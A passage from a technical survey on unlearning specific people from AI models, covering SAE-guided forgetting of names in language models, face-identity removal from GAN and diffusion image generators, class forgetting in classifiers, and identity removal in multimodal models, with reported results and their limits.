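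Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, take a different approach. They don't look for facts about the person at all. They use the SAE latents that distinguish known from unknown names, and train the model until a famous name such as Stephen King looks unfamiliar to it. If z is a latent's value before the SAE sets negative numbers to zero, the loss at one layer is

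Σ_known max(z + 1, 0) + Σ_unknown max(1 − z, 0)

The first sum pushes the known-entity latents below −1, and the second pushes the unknown-entity latents above 1. Once both conditions hold, the loss is zero and no longer changes the weights, unlike in gradient ascent. The only training text is the person's name, and the loss applies only at its last token. Each step uses one randomly chosen layer, because training all layers at once was unstable.

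Yamashita and colleagues tested the method on 100 people from RWKU. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on questions about the target fell from 81.1 to 46.8 percent, while accuracy on related knowledge fell only from 83.9 to 83.5 percent. In Gemma 2 9B, accuracy fell from 80.1 to 57.1 percent on the target and from 83.7 to 82.2 percent on related knowledge. General abilities changed little. These scores are not directly comparable with those for CAE because the two studies used different methods to mark answers.

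The researchers stopped training with each method before accuracy on related knowledge fell by more than 10 percent, which helps explain the neighbours' high scores. The methods should therefore be compared by how much each one made the model forget about the target within that limit. Gradient ascent on sentences about the person left target accuracy at 69.1 percent in Llama. RMU, which pushed the vector at the last token of the name in a random direction, lowered it to 56.9 percent. Much of the effect may thus come from disturbing the name's vector at all, with the known and unknown latents adding about ten points. That would fit the earlier evidence that models may not normally rely on these latents.

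Yamashita and colleagues looked for changes inside Llama by measuring, as Geva and colleagues had, what share of the 50 top-scoring words at the name related to the person. Gradient ascent left this share almost unchanged, even when the model no longer gave correct answers. The SAE-guided method reduced it substantially, especially in the middle and later layers. The identifier hypothesis predicts this reduction if the training stops a name from retrieving its attributes. The attributes could still be in the weights, where a question that describes *The Shining* without naming its author could retrieve them.

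This measurement comes from models trained until they answered no questions about the target correctly, or until training reached its limit. The good scores for neighbours come from earlier in training, when the models still answered nearly half of those questions correctly. Yamashita and colleagues found that training further with gradient ascent or NPO caused large losses of other knowledge. When they tracked three people throughout training with their own method, knowledge about neighbours stayed high as knowledge about the targets fell.

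## Removing one person's face from an image generator

Finding and editing weights can remove a person from an image generator only if the weights hold something about that person. A generator can draw a likeness of someone who was never in its training data, and then the weights hold nothing about them to find. Researchers still want to stop generators from drawing particular people, because others can use this ability to make fake images of them.

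### From a code to a face

*Generative Unlearning for Any Identity* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses EG3D, an image generator trained on FFHQ, a large collection of face photographs. EG3D is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained to make pictures that a second network classifies as real, while the second network is trained to tell those pictures from real ones.

EG3D first turns random numbers into a *code*, w. A network G turns the code into features that describe a face in three dimensions, and a renderer R turns those features into a picture from a camera position c:

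image = R(G(w); c)

The codes form a continuous space, so a small change in the code gives a slightly different face. An *inversion network* estimates the code for a given photograph, even if the person was not in the training data.

An inverted code has 14 rows of 512 numbers, or 7,168 in total, while the finished picture has 786,432 (512 × 512 pixels with three colour values each). The code is far too short to list the pixels, so the generator must supply what faces have in common and use the code for what is particular to this face.

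This is strong evidence that a network can compose a face from shared factors, as in the sum hypothesis. The generator cannot have learned a neuron dedicated to someone who was not in its training data, whereas CLIP has neurons for a few very famous people. The factors may not be ones we would name, such as "wide jaw", and the generator may still have memorised some of its training faces.

Earlier methods could stop a GAN from generating one shared feature, such as beards or hats, but this does not remove a specific person, just as ablating the "physicist" feature does not remove Einstein.

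### Redirecting one code

GUIDE, a method by Seo and colleagues, changes which face the generator draws for a person's code. It needs only one photograph of the person, which the inversion network turns into the code w_u.

GUIDE then chooses a replacement. The average code, w̄, produces an average-looking face, but someone who already looks average would hardly change. GUIDE therefore starts at the person's code, passes through the average and continues for a fixed distance d on the other side:

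w_t = w̄ − d (w_u − w̄) / ‖w_u − w̄‖

Seo and colleagues set d to 30. Negative values gave a target that still resembled the person, and values of 50 or more gave distorted faces.

Finally, GUIDE trains G to draw the target's face from the person's code, using three losses:

- The *local* loss compares the new generator's output for w_u with the original generator's output for w_t. It adds up differences in the three-dimensional features, in the general look of the pictures, and in identity as judged by a face recognition network.
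- The *adjacency* loss covers other photographs of the same person, which have slightly different codes. It adds the same random offset, up to 15 units long, to w_u and w_t, and applies the local loss to the new pair.
- The *global* loss protects other people. It draws random codes and penalises any difference in look between the new generator's pictures and the original's.

Training takes about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. The table shows results for celebrities who were not in FFHQ. The two middle columns give the similarity between the faces generated from the same code before and after training, so lower scores mean more thorough removal. The last column gives the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of the images from the two generators. A lower FID means less change.

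| Version | Photograph used | Other photographs of the person | Change in images overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average face as target, local loss | 0.12 | 0.28 | 9.5 |
| With the target beyond the average | 0.02 | 0.15 | 13.0 |
| With the adjacency loss added | 0.01 | 0.14 | 13.6 |
| With the global loss added (GUIDE) | 0.03 | 0.17 | 7.9 |

Moving the target accounted for most of the removal, but it also changed other images more. The adjacency loss added little with the moved target, although it helped more when the target was the average face. The global loss then reversed much of the change to other images but made the removal slightly less effective.

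FID is a weak test of whether removing one person's face damages other people's faces. It compares whole sets of pictures, so a generator could turn one lookalike of the removed person into someone else with almost no effect on the score.

When GUIDE removes a person who was not in the generator's original training data, it creates an entity-specific component. The generator had nothing specific to that person before GUIDE's training, but afterwards its weights divert that person's code.

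*LEGATO* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a later method, freezes the generator's weights and trains small adapters between its layers, so the added part is easy to see. In the paper's comparison on celebrities, the similarity for other photographs of the person was 0.18, against 0.23 for GUIDE, and FID was 6.1, against 7.4. But anyone with the model's files could remove the adapters and get the original face back.

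### Removing many people

GUIDE removes one person at a time. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SUGAR*, tested what happens as the requests add up, and proposed a method that does less damage. SUGAR trains a network to choose a replacement for each person, which may keep traits such as glasses or hair. It also samples codes around each removed person and estimates how much each weight θ_i matters for drawing those faces. If F_i is that estimate and θ_i* the weight's original value, SUGAR adds the penalty

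½ Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_i*)²

so that the weights most important to nearby faces change least.

The table gives face similarity before and after removal for people from FFHQ. A good method has high scores for the people it keeps and low scores for the people it removes.

| People removed | Kept: GUIDE | Kept: SUGAR | Removed: GUIDE | Removed: SUGAR |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
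| 5 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.45 | −0.03 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.36 | −0.04 | 0.24 |

After 50 removals with GUIDE, the people it should have kept were about as unrecognisable as the people it removed. SUGAR preserved the other people much better, but its images still looked more like the removed people, and the gap between kept and removed people was only 0.12 by the end.

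When removal requests came in four successive rounds of two people each, GUIDE's similarity score for everyone else fell from 0.33 after the first round to 0.22 after the last. SUGAR's score rose slightly, from 0.57 to 0.62, but its images of these people still changed, as their FID worsened from 68 to 100.

Nguyen and colleagues also asked participants to match original faces to generated ones, because similarity scores do not show when a person stops being recognisable. For people the generator was supposed to keep, participants chose correctly 86 percent of the time with SUGAR and 1.9 percent with GUIDE. They mostly failed to recognise removed people with either method. Each question had only six or seven responses, but the difference for kept people is too large for the small number of responses to matter.

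Nguyen and colleagues also found that GUIDE's replacement faces form a recognisable cluster. Someone could therefore feed in a photograph and work out that its subject had asked to be removed. SUGAR's more varied replacements make this harder.

### Damage to people who look alike

The losses among people who should have been kept depended on how close their codes were to the removed person's. Nguyen and colleagues sampled codes at increasing distances from that person's code. At distances of 35 to 40, the faces visibly shifted towards the replacement, while faces from codes further away were almost unchanged. The training had redirected codes only up to 15 units away, so the disturbance reached more than twice as far as intended.

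If a generator represents a person only as a location in a space of shared factors, removing that person means blocking a region of the space. A region that is too small misses other photographs of the same person, such as one taken in different light, while a region that is too large also blocks people who look like them. Widening the region does not always improve removal. When Seo and colleagues doubled the maximum offset from 15 to 30, the similarity for other photographs of the person stayed at 0.21. There may be no region that contains one identical twin and not the other.

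Someone may also be able to get around a blocked region by searching for a new code that makes the altered generator draw the person again. Such a code may well exist, because the shared factors are still there. These tests don't check for one, since they use codes from the original inversion network.

### When the space keeps people apart

The damage should be smaller in a space where different people are farther apart. Arc2Face is a *diffusion model*, which turns random noise into a picture in steps. A vector of 512 numbers from ArcFace, a face recognition network, determines whose face it draws. ArcFace learns to place photographs of the same person close together and photographs of different people far apart.

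Cancino Estrada, Díaz Lupone and colleagues (2026), in *PIU*, measured this separation in a collection of celebrity photographs. A photograph and its nearest neighbour typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 when they showed the same person and about 0.25 when they showed different people. Few pairs fell in between, which leaves room to block one person without affecting another.

At each step, the model predicts the noise to remove. If ε_f is the original model's prediction for the person being removed, and ε_a its prediction for a replacement person, PIU trains the new model to predict

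ε_a − η (ε_f − ε_a)

for the removed person's vector. With η at zero, the model would simply imitate the replacement, but traces of the original face remained. Larger values push further away from it. PIU also trains on blends of the person's vectors, to cover the region they span, and penalises changes in its predictions for other people. It alters only 4.3 percent of the model's weights.

Across 50 people, average similarity to the removed person fell from 0.78 to 0.31, while other people's similarity to themselves fell only from 0.75 to 0.72. In a separate test on ten people, leaving out the penalty caused other people's similarity to themselves to drop to 0.23 and their similarity to the replacement to rise to 0.40, because the model had started to draw everyone as the replacement.

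The 0.72 score is an average over people in general. The score for each removed person's closest lookalikes would be more informative.

PIU replaces the removed person with someone whose cosine similarity to them is about 0.2, nearly as close as different people usually get. A more distant replacement, at 0.1, removed the person more thoroughly but made the pictures worse. *The Nearest Target Is the Wrong One* (2026), a follow-up on the same generator, argues against choosing the closest replacement.

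Another approach is to find the features that carry identity. *IREU* (2026) compares pairs of pictures that differ only in a swapped face and disturbs only the features that differ most, because disturbing all of them harms the pictures. But these features carry everyone's identity, so the method still has to train the model to leave other people's features unchanged.

### Classes with distinctive features

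Image classifiers, which sort pictures into fixed categories, are a useful comparison because training gives each category its own label. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MeGU*, describe a category as a set of features. The features that dinosaurs share with wolves are *associated*, and the rest of the dinosaur features are *unique*. Making a classifier forget dinosaurs should remove only the unique features.

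MeGU first uses a multimodal language model, which handles both pictures and text, to estimate how similar the categories are. Based on these estimates, it gives each picture of the unwanted category a new label that is related to the old one but not too close. It then adds two noise patterns to the picture. One strengthens features of the new label, including those the two categories share, and the other suppresses features of the old label. Training on these altered pictures, together with ordinary pictures of other categories, should break the link between the pictures and their old label while sparing the shared features.

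In one test with 100 categories, accuracy on rockets fell from 93 percent to zero, while accuracy on the others stayed at 92 percent. Reaching zero is easy, because a classifier has a separate output for each category and one could switch off the output for rockets. In a harder test, which removed rockets from a broader category of vehicles, accuracy on everything else was about 2.5 points higher than with an older method that suppresses all of a category's features together. This fits the idea that shared and unique features are separate, but the scores do not show which features the training removed.

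### Models that know a name as well as a face

An image generator can build a stranger's face from generic features, but a multimodal language model can answer "Where does this person live?" from a photograph only if it has stored a link between the face and the home town.

In *Where Identity Lives*, Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026) looked for where a person's identity is represented in LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model they had fine-tuned on profiles of invented people. They ran causal tracing after swapping either the name or the photograph in a question. The MLP layers that mattered most were layers 0 to 5 for names and layers 7 to 12 for faces. The layers for faces are presumably later because the model first has to combine information from across the picture.

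Copying only the MLP weights from the fine-tuned model into one that had never seen the profiles gave 79 percent of the improvement from copying both MLP and attention weights. Copying only the attention weights gave 58 percent. The two overlap, but the MLP layers seem to hold more of what the model learned about the profiles. As with TOFU's invented authors, the result may not carry over to real people.

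The removal method, PAVA, applies negative preference optimisation, the loss used on text models, to a quarter of the MLP layers. It also trains the model to keep its original answers to questions that do not depend on identity, such as hair colour, about the same photographs. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy on questions about removed people fell from 84 to 36 percent, and accuracy on questions about other people fell from 83 to 75 percent. Applying the same loss throughout the language model left accuracy at 60 percent for removed people and reduced it slightly more for other people than PAVA did.

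The choice of layers mattered. Training the same number of randomly chosen MLP layers reduced correct answers to below 1 percent for everyone, so it broke the model instead of removing only the target person.

Names and faces enter through different layers, so removing what a model recalls from a person's name may not remove what it recalls from their face. Ko and colleagues tested this in LLaVA by removing first what the model could recall from names, then what it could recall from faces. When each step trained only the layers for that kind of input, correct answers about photographs of the removed people fell from 72 to 38 percent, while correct answers to name questions about other people fell only from 36 to 34 percent. When both steps trained the whole language model, correct answers about the photographs fell only to 64 percent, and correct answers to name questions about other people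 fell to 18 percent.

Text-to-image generators also link names to faces. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) erases celebrities such as Bruce Lee from one such generator and checks that it can still draw others, including Marilyn Monroe and Tom Cruise. Neither looks much like Lee, so this test is easier than one with lookalikes.
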